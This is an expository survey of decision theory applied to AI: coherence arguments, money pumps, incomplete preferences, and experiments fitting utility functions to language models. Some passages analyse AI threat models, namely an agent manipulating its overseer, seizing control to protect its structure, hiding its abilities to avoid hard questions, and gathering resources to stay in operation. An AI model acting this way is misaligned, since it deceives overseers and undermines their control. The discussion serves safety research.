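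Step 4 yields the *independence axiom*, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better. Hammond allows only branches with positive probability, to avoid the trivial result that no consequence is ever regrettable. An ordering with these properties can still give one consideration absolute priority, as when a robot refuses any extra risk of a fall, however large the gain in speed. Hammond excludes this with a continuity premise, under which a small change in the odds cannot make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable. With continuity added, the system must maximise expected utility, as it must under the better-known axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

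The derivation establishes less about completeness than it seems to. A commenter on the summary objected that it shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as complete. Someone who has to pick a drink will pick one, even if they cannot compare coffee and tea. But such a person cannot treat every unranked pair as a tie. If tea is unranked against both a good coffee and a slightly worse one, treating both pairs as ties would, by step 3, make the worse coffee as good as the better one. They can avoid this by giving up consistency, for example by refusing the worse coffee after turning down the better one.

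The unrestricted domain is also a strong premise, because no real robot faces every possible tree. Hammond accepts that the ordering may be far too complicated for anyone to work out, and compares it to the perfect strategy for chess, which exists even though nobody can find it. The theorem therefore describes a standard that a real system can at best approximate.

### Machina's mother

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son argues that she should toss again, because she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, but she refuses.

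Few people would call the mother confused, yet she violates both independence and consistency. She is indifferent between the children, so under independence, replacing one with the other in half of the cases should make no difference, and the toss should be no better than giving the treat to her son outright. Under consistency, a mother who preferred tossing would toss for ever, because the choices ahead of her are the same after the coin lands as they were before. This mother stops because she has already tossed the coin.

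Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend choices like hers. (They use "consequentialism" for the premise Hammond calls consistency.) They suggest that chances can be valuable in themselves, so that a one-in-two chance of a treat is worth more than half a treat. A second toss would then undo the benefit of the first, because if the mother tossed again whenever the coin favoured her daughter, her daughter's overall chance would drop to a quarter and her son's would rise to three quarters.

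They also consider a harder case with three people. One can give a good to the first person, or toss a coin between the other two, with a small loss to whoever wins. Someone who cares about equal chances may prefer the toss. But after the toss, giving the good to the first person looks better, because it avoids the loss. A *myopic* chooser plans to honour the toss and then breaks the plan. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees breaking the plan and never tosses, while a *resolute* one tosses and sticks to the result. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a sophisticated chooser can also toss and stick to the result, since breaking the plan would take away the fair chance that the toss gave the other two.

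*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes the related argument that if people's attitudes to risky prospects help to define what they want, one cannot show that they are irrational by pointing to the choices those attitudes lead to. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* likewise argues that rejecting independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent.

Hammond's premises can accommodate the mother if we count "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother ignored the toss" as separate consequences. The mother then prefers the former and has no reason to toss again. Hammond welcomes redescribing outcomes this way, and holds that anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of its consequences. Bradley and Stefánsson note that doing so satisfies the premise formally but perhaps not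 in spirit.

### Consequentialism with several players

In a game with several players, the consequences of a strategy depend on what the others do. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) compares two definitions of consequentialism for such games. Under the *preference-based* definition, a player's ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities each gives to the consequences, given the player's beliefs. The *utility-based* definition also requires the ranking to follow the expected value of a single utility function over consequences. Game theorists usually assume the utility-based definition when they write payoffs at the ends of a game tree.

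The utility-based version always implies the preference-based one, but Perea constructs a three-player game in which the reverse fails. Player 1 has a strategy that leads to the same ending whichever of two actions player 3 takes, but player 1's payoff is −1 if player 3 takes one action and 1 if player 3 takes the other. All other payoffs are 0. No utility function over endings can reproduce these preferences, which seem circular. They are still consequentialist in the preference-based sense, but only because the condition never applies. It compares cases in which different beliefs lead to the same probabilities of the various endings, and this game has no such cases because the probabilities for any two of player 1's strategies together determine everything that player 1 believes.

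Perea proves that the two versions coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone sees all past moves, or if there are only two players and neither forgets anything. These results assume that the player maximises the expected value of some payoff, which may depend on more than the ending, and that no strategy weakly dominates another. Outside such cases, an analyst who assigns utilities to a game's endings makes a stronger assumption than that the player cares only about endings. This matters for groups of AI agents that cannot see everything the others have done.

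### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* starts from a much weaker definition of consequentialism. It counts any agent as a consequentialist if its choice, which may be random, depends only on the ordered list of lotteries on offer, so even an agent that always takes the first lottery qualifies.

The argument depends mostly on a second assumption. A leader must appoint a successor before knowing which decision the successor will face. Suppose one candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every possible decision. The leader is *reflectively stable* if, whenever there is such a candidate, the leader's appointment leads to the same overall odds of each result as appointing that candidate. A leader who always takes the first item on a list fails this test, because they would appoint the first candidate even if that candidate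 always takes the last item and the second candidate is an exact copy of the leader.

Machina's mother also fails if her choice depends only on the lotteries on offer. Suppose she has two candidates to stand in for her on one of two equally likely days.

- In the first situation, the stand-in is free to choose on either day. Candidate 1 would always toss a coin, as the mother would, so her daughter has a chance of one half. Candidate 2 would toss on Monday but give the treat to the son on Tuesday, so the daughter's chance is one quarter. Stability requires the mother to produce the odds that candidate 1 offers.
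- In the second situation, the son gets the treat on Tuesday whatever the stand-in does. On Monday, candidate 1 would give it to the daughter, whose overall chance is one half. Candidate 2 would toss a coin on Monday, as the mother would, so the daughter's chance is one quarter. Stability now requires the odds that candidate 2 offers.

The mother faces the same two lotteries in the same order both times, so she cannot respond differently. The general proof uses this construction to show that the alternatives an agent rejects all lie on one side of its choice in the space of lotteries. The agent therefore always chooses the lottery that is furthest in a single direction, and this direction is its utility function. If several lotteries tie, the agent uses a second utility function to choose between them, then a third, and so on.

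The proof is elegant, but the mother has a good reason to be unstable. In the second situation, candidate 1 gives the children equal chances overall, which is what she wanted from the coin. She would appoint someone who acts differently from her because that person serves her aims better. The essay acknowledges that people rarely choose their own successors. The hope is that a similar result holds for thought, since settling on a plan resembles choosing who one will be later. But a real agent must work out the odds for itself, and thinking can improve its predictions. Until someone proves a version that allows for this, the theorem is weak evidence about how an AI system will behave.

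### Why any behaviour maximises something

One can redescribe outcomes to make sense of anyone's choices, not only the mother's. In another of Perea's examples, someone who has decided to leave an argument with a friend called Barbara slams the door only if they believe she would have shouted had they stayed. This person is not a consequentialist if consequences include only what people actually do, but is one if consequences also include what Barbara would have done.

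Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who both work on AI safety, argue that this freedom makes "it maximises expected utility" an almost empty description. An outcome could be a whole history h, meaning everything the system observed and did. For any policy, one can then define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one that the policy could have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise

The policy always scores 1, the maximum. When nothing is random, only one of the histories the system can reach scores 1, as with the utility function that rewards the delivery robot for spinning in the corridor.

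The consequentialist condition, which requires a system to treat options with equal payoffs alike, becomes trivial in the same way. If each payoff records which option the system took, no two payoffs are equal, so even a system that always takes the first option on the list meets the condition.

Hammond's theorem is still valid when consequences include history, but it becomes hard to apply. Its unrestricted domain assumption requires trees in which any consequence can follow any sequence of moves, but "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" cannot follow a sequence without a toss. The more history each consequence includes, the fewer of the proof's trees are possible. Deriving anything about behaviour requires outcomes that a system can reach by more than one route.

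### Three repairs

One can specify in advance which features count as part of an outcome. If only the cup's final position and the time of delivery count, a robot that insists on one of two equally fast corridors fails the test. Economists often do this without saying so, because they already know roughly what people want. For an AI system, the tasks it performs well and the obstacles it overcomes are some evidence of which outcomes matter to it.

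The description has to be coarse, however. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the exact final state of a closed physical system determines its whole history, and a utility function over exact final states would be as permissive as one over histories. But a coarse description can leave out how the children were treated, and Machina's mother would then be classified as incoherent when she is only being fair.

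Requiring a simple utility function avoids having to choose a list of permitted outcomes. For a complicated policy, the function U above is usually about as long as a description of the policy itself, so it explains nothing. Some measures of goal-directedness penalise complexity for this reason. But a simplicity requirement does not exclude the spinning robot, because "the number of spins" is a very simple utility function. Yudkowsky's condition, that there is no better description without goals, does exclude it, because "it spins" is shorter and predicts just as much.

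Finally, one can require the system to care about states of the world long after it acts. This excludes the spinning robot and supports the strongest predictions, since a system that cares about the distant future may have reasons to gather resources and stay in operation. But this requirement concerns what the system wants, and no theorem about consistent choice implies it. For example, a robot that cares only about delivering this cup in the next five minutes can satisfy all of Hammond's premises.

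The best way to judge an AI system is to limit the outcomes before testing and then choose the simplest remaining candidate. Concern for the distant future is better tested as a separate hypothesis, because if it were part of the definition, calling a system a consequentialist would assume it has the most worrying trait.

### Future states or whole trajectories

AI safety researchers disagree about whether highly capable systems would care mainly about future states. Some expect this because solving difficult, unfamiliar problems usually requires searching for actions that bring about a particular result, and a system that is good at this will tend to treat everything else as a means. Others point out that a system can also have preferences about what happens along the way. For example, it might want to cure a disease while remaining under human control throughout. This is a preference over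 *trajectories*, meaning whole courses of events, and a system can pursue it consistently.

Others accept that utility functions over trajectories are possible, and even that capable systems will probably have them, but do not find this reassuring and want to see the function written down. "Remaining under human control" might turn out to be so complicated that training would be unlikely to produce it. People can also easily imagine a different compromise between the cure and human control in each situation without noticing that no single rule produces them all. And if a system uses different utility functions in different situations, then whichever one it is using gives it a reason to rewrite itself to use that one everywhere.

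The reply is that a single utility function can represent all such preferences, so there need be no conflict for the system to remove. This is correct, but it is true because utility functions can represent so many kinds of preferences, and it does not make any particular function likely. Both sides can accept that an advanced system would care about results and about other things as well. The remaining question, which preferences training produces, is empirical. Hammond's theorem cannot settle it, because his premises hold equally well for a system that cares only about the future and for many that do not.

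### Reasoning about consequences or about one's own structure

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents more finely. It assumes a boundary between an agent and its environment, and extends a partially observable Markov decision process, without its reward function, to include the agent's internal states. An agent's utility can then depend on four things. A paperclip maximiser cares about the state of the environment. An agent that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality cares about its observations, and one that wants only to be happy cares about its internal state. "Twitch-bot" cares about its actions, and wants only to twitch. All four are *consequential* agents because they choose actions to bring about what they value.

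A *structural* agent instead evaluates its own decision function, the rule that turns its internal states into actions. It works out which rule would be best to have and follows it. If two systems both want a human overseer's approval, the consequential one picks whichever action will win the most approval, so it has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, perhaps by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves a reward. The structural one implements the decision function that the overseer would approve of most. This removes part of the incentive, because an overseer would disapprove of a function that openly manipulates people, but the overseer could still approve of an unsafe function that looks safe.

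Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of agent. For any structural agent of this type, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to the action its decision function prescribes in each internal state and 0 to every other action. A consequential agent that maximises this function one step at a time behaves identically, although its reasoning is quite different. The triviality argument uses the same construction.

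An agent's values can also differ in kind from its way of making decisions. For example, an agent might value having a particular decision function but choose its actions by their consequences. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* predicts that such an agent would seize control of the world to protect its preferred structure, unless it cared only about the present moment. Structural reasoning also has a weakness, because scoring a decision function usually requires knowing which inputs it will receive, and these can depend on the function. For example, a question-answering system that scores well on easy questions could gain by hiding its abilities so that people do not ask it hard ones.

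## Testing choices against expected utility theory

Hammond derived a preference ordering from behaviour in decision trees. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had started more directly, from axioms about an agent's preferences between gambles. Investigators can check these axioms against a system's choices. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether advanced systems will have to satisfy them.

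### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
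- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and will keep Y when Z is likely enough.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as both gambles yield the same thing otherwise.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Only the zero point and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

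Suppose the delivery robot prefers bringing coffee to bringing tea, and tea to water. We can assign coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. The robot will be indifferent between bringing tea for certain and some gamble between coffee and water. If that gamble has a 60% chance of coffee, tea has a utility of 0.6. By independence, we can replace tea with this gamble wherever it appears, so a 50% chance of tea (and otherwise water) is as good as a 30% chance of coffee. A robot that satisfies the axioms must therefore prefer a 35% chance of coffee to a 50% chance of tea, and choosing the tea gamble would violate an axiom.

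### Money pumps and the coherence argument

The theorem gives no reason to expect that an AI system will satisfy the axioms. The usual reason for expecting this is that violating them leaves an agent worse off. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. Suppose it starts with an apple and £1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It now has the same apple and 97p, and after 99 trades it has the apple and 1p.

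This is a money pump, but it works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose trading stops as soon as the agent refuses an offer, and the agent knows all three offers in advance. It can predict that if it had the carrot, it would buy back the apple. Buying the carrot would therefore leave it with the apple, and it prefers the banana to the apple. So it buys the banana for a penny and refuses the next offer. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents that plan ahead.

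The *coherence argument* applies this reasoning to AI:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is *dominated* if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will therefore behave as expected utility maximisers.

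Bales traces versions of this argument to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and to Yudkowsky. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports the claim about dominated strategies. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor a similar one by Savage mentions dominated strategies. *Dutch book* theorems do concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, and an agent with consistent beliefs can still have cyclic preferences.

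The closest candidate is the *complete class theorem*. Under this theorem, a policy that chooses an action for each observation is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero. For the delivery robot without its camera, the long route has a utility of 8 whether the floor by the stairs is wet or dry, while the short route averages −5 on a wet floor and 10 on a dry one. Neither route dominates the other. The short route is best if the probability of a wet floor is below 2/15, and the long route is best if it is above 2/15. Adding a pointless stop to the long route lowers its utility to 7 in either case, so that policy is not best for any probability. But this calculation takes the utilities as given. The theorem supplies probabilities for an agent whose preferences are already complete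 and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent's preferences must have those properties.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they are not theorems about all agents, because each relies on assumptions about how the agent responds to offers.

### Options that the agent has not ranked

Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent may have no preference between two options because it is indifferent, or because it has not ranked them. We can find out which by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

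Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar to pay, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has not ranked B against either. It starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer A to B. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again, which would leave it with its original egg and a dollar less.

However, the agent's preferences did not force it to accept either offer. Thornley suggests that it follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent may still swap the egg for the album, but it must then refuse A-minus, because A-minus is worse than the egg it gave up. Refusing does not go against its preferences, since it does not prefer A-minus to the album.

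Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness. Thornley assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if that choice offers something no worse than what it is turning down. The rule also cannot force the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the rule excluded Y for being worse than an earlier option X, and the agent had to take Z, which is worse than Y. Z would then also be worse than X, so the rule would have excluded it too. However, the rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past, which violates Hammond's consistency premise.

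Yudkowsky replied that the premises the complete class theorem assumes are easy to justify. He argued that preferences must be transitive because an agent with cyclic preferences loses money to the fruit trader. He also argued that they must be complete, because if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent will not object. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule will object. The fruit trader example also shows only that preferences must be *acyclic*, which is weaker than transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, acyclicity requires only that it not prefer C to A, while transitivity requires that it prefer A to C.

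One commenter found a money pump for some of these cases. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and C. It pays a dollar to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. It then accepts a dollar to go back to C, since it prefers C plus a dollar to A, and has lost a dollar overall. Thornley accepted this but noted that it does not cover an agent that has not ranked A and C, since a dollar may not be enough to make it go back.

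Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something that steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and still cannot be viewed as a maximiser. Another participant described an agent that collects apples and bananas, and prefers one basket to another only if it has more of one fruit and no less of the other. The agent does not rank three apples and two bananas against two apples and four bananas. With Thornley's rule added, it can keep collecting fruit without being exploited by the money pump.

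Thornley is right that the theorems do not establish the premise. But critics pointed out that Thornley's agents need foresight and an extra rule, and that a similarly capable agent with complete preferences would often be simpler. Thornley agrees that developers who build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. Thornley still rejects the claim that the threat of money pumps would turn any other kind of capable agent into one.

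Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's agent looks ahead at its available plans, discards any that are worse than another, and picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen calls this rule Dynamic Strong Maximality and proves that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. The proof requires only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. The result also holds under uncertainty for agents that predict their own later choices.

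Because each rejected option restricts later choices, such an agent might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen shows that this never happens if no new options appear. If unexpected options do appear, some choices become fixed. But when the agent ranks all the options within each class and none across classes, its choice among the best options from the different classes remains arbitrary, however many choices it faces.

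A commenter objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour this plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water and picks one arbitrarily. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred the hay. A tester therefore cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from complete ones in a single run, and has to restart the agent several times or make small improvements to the options. The distinction matters to researchers who want to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down.

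### The costs of coherence

Even if a money pump exists, protecting against it may not be worthwhile. Bales begins with continuity, where nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C violates continuity if it will accept no risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. Such an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same to avoid a 0.01% risk. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

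The money pumps that do exist often pose little threat, because a trader can use one only if they know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. Fraudsters and hostile states usually have easier methods, such as lies, threats and better information, which also work on perfect expected utility maximisers.

Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that an agent could put into, say, understanding financial markets better. Calculating expected utilities exactly is intractable when an agent describes the world in fine detail. An agent with cyclic preferences may not even want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the last preference might pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent considers worse.

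Company boards face strong competition, but many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Bales infers that the danger of exploitation is small in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh it. The comparison with a single agent is loose, since a board is made up of several people, but competition has not eliminated this well-known source of intransitivity.

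Bales concludes that advanced systems will probably be pushed towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model behaviour. But by the triviality argument, even a proof that a system maximises expected utility would not help predict its actions without some restriction on its utility function.

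Katja Grace reaches a similar view in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). Grace argues that the risk of losses will change an agent's preferences only if roughly these conditions hold: the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to make fixing it a priority, the prospect of loss motivates the agent to become consistent, and it can alter its own preferences. The agent's developers could also make the change. Grace therefore expects some pressure towards coherence but thinks it may often be too weak to matter.

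Grace also argues that this pressure would usually make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will sometimes trade fifteen blue balls for a red one and sometimes trade a red one for ten blue ones. It loses five blue balls each time it does both. If it became consistent, it would be more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve blue balls per red one than to acquire a strange new goal, such as riding a dolphin. It would then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. This is plausible for agents that start with ordinary goals, but Grace does not estimate how strong the pressure is.

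### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers can measure how coherent a large language model's preferences are by asking it thousands of questions about them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often each model would choose one outcome over another.

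They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses x about 84% of the time. The test is whether utilities fitted to some of the choices predict the rest.

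Mazeika and colleagues found that a fitted utility function could predict language models' choices between outcomes, and that its predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would have produced cycles in 25% of triples. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, even when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with an election.

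Another test used open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities also apply to a different kind of question, although it is well short of consistent maximisation.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues counted a model's preferences as more complete if it chose more decisively and gave the same answer when the wording changed. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" can give the same answer every time without having ranked the options in Thornley's sense. Testing whether it has ranked them requires improving one option and seeing whether the choice changes.

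### Improving one option at a time

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by writing three progressively better and three progressively worse versions of each of a set of outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. After checks by people and by another AI model, they had 100 seven-step "ladders". They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model's rate of choosing the ladder's outcome should never fall as that outcome improves.

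Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the sequences passed. The highest pass rate was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 set to reason in writing before answering. The lowest was 10.1%, for a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models could identify the better steps, since their choices matched the intended order in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two steps of the same ladder.

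Coherence did not grow steadily with size. The three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had these pass rates:

| Version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, and it helped five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it. The exception was GLM-4.5, whose pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

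The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. The models did much better by looser measures. A curve without reversals fitted the choice rates closely, and knowing the step helped to predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders. The models therefore generally respond to improvements, but with frequent exceptions.

Ajayi and colleagues treat these exceptions as intransitive preferences, in which the model prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but prefers B to the improved A. Incomplete preferences could produce the same pattern. If a model has not ranked B against either version of A but has to answer anyway, it may pick A the first time and B the second. Pass rates were lowest for outcomes involving religion and personal freedom, where people's values conflict, and highest for those involving life and species. Incomplete preferences could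 explain these differences, but so could inconsistent training data, as Ajayi and colleagues suggest.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that models satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms more consistently when they reasoned before answering. They wrote questions to test each axiom and recorded how often models' choices satisfied it. The result held across model families and sizes, and models that answered without reasoning often violated basic requirements.

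Tak and colleagues examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. When it chose between a certain sum and a gamble with known odds, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the certain sum. However, it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. Its attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. It almost never gambled when told to act frightened, and it gambled more often when told to act angry, even if the certain sum was larger than the gamble's average payout. A utility function fitted under one prompt may therefore not apply under another.

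Moral choices also depend on how the researcher presents them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of scenarios, which varied in severity and in the order of the options. Across the 60 resulting sets of choices, a single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's majority choices in 60% of cases. Only 13% met the stricter standard of choosing the higher-ranked principle at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

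Models are also inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would be willing to pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. This is a problem for AI agents that shop or book travel by fitting a utility function to such judgements.

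### What happens when models can decline to choose

Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" hides whether that answer is a preference or a guess. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The share of such neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%.

Allowing neutral answers affects how well a model's stated values match its choices in concrete moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about its values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them dropped to around zero or below, because too few definite choices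 remained to build a reliable ranking.

Some of the most troubling findings may depend on the question format. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two scales for rating the value of lives in different countries. A four-point scale with no neutral option produced a ranking of countries, while a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint produced much more uniform scores.

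Forced choices have some merit, because real decisions often have to go one way or the other, and a small bias could matter if a model made millions of them. But to test whether a model's preferences are complete, an experimenter must let it express indifference and must distinguish this from a refusal to rank. An answer of "equal" is compatible with completeness, while "it depends" may mean that the model has not ranked the options or that the question left out relevant information. Improving one option slightly would help to show which.

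### Training penalties for incoherence

If coherence is useful, developers could train for it directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes generating artificial choice problems, collecting a model's answers, and calculating how far they are from any answers a consistent agent could give. Training could then penalise that distance. Nobody would have to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

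For beliefs, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit, as a fraction of the bets' total face value, that someone could make by betting against the model. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. If it bets according to these probabilities, it should pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. It then pays £1.10 for the pair and gets back £1 whatever the weather. The loss is 10p on tickets with a total face value of £2, so the penalty is 0.05. A penalty of zero means the stated probabilities are consistent.

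For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about choices on a budget. Suppose a model has £10 to spend. When coffee costs £1 and tea £2, it buys two coffees and four teas. When the prices are reversed, it buys four coffees and two teas. Both times, the other combination would have cost only £8, so each combination seems better than the other. No utility function that always favours having more can explain this. The inconsistency disappears only if one ignores alternatives that cost 80% or more of the budget, so the penalty is 0.2.

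A third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, using choices about how to divide money between possible events. Andrews knows of no study that has applied this kind of test to language models. *Revealed Rationality* does not report a training experiment either, but it cites several studies in which other kinds of training made models' probability estimates more consistent.

GPT-3.5 already came close to a perfect score on the budget test in 2023, with an average penalty below 0.003. But those experiments used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and inconsistencies are easier to find with more of both. Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because there is no clear reason why its answers as a doctor and as an investor should reflect the same preferences.

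The penalties do not depend on which outcomes the model prefers. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. Training a model to pass would also weaken the result as evidence for the coherence argument, since the consistency would come from the penalty and not from any general tendency of capable systems.

### From consistent answers to goals

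When a system passes one of these tests, at least one utility function fits its recorded choices. Usually many do, and they can give different predictions for untested choices. Passing also does not show how the system chose, since a large enough table of answers could pass too. Even if the fitted function predicts further answers of the same kind, it may not predict what the system does when working on a task.

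Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices as *Utility Engineering* did, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. They told the models in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. One version of the prompt used an outcome that the model ranked highly, and the other used one that it ranked low.

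Promising the models a higher-ranked outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of their work. A panel of AI judges, who did not know which outcome each piece of work was for, preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. The models did not ignore the promises entirely, since their work got worse when success would fund something generally harmful.

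The models may not have believed that a sponsor would really pay, so they might work harder if the consequences were real. But the experiment shows that a utility function can predict a model's answers very well without predicting its effort. Anyone using fitted utilities to forecast what an AI agent will do should first check that they predict its actions in a similar setting.

One way to narrow the gap is to make models carry out the tasks they choose, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did with twenty models. The models had similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Such preferences could directly affect a model's work, for example if it steers a conversation towards tasks it prefers.

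A system can fail the test and still have goals. The agent that collects apples and bananas violates completeness but still gathers as much fruit as it can. An AI system that has not ranked two harmful plans against each other could still carry out one of them competently.

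## Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

A policy can make consistent choices without pursuing goals, so researchers who want to measure goal-directedness usually start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. This is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that we are justified in calling something an agent to the extent that this strategy works.

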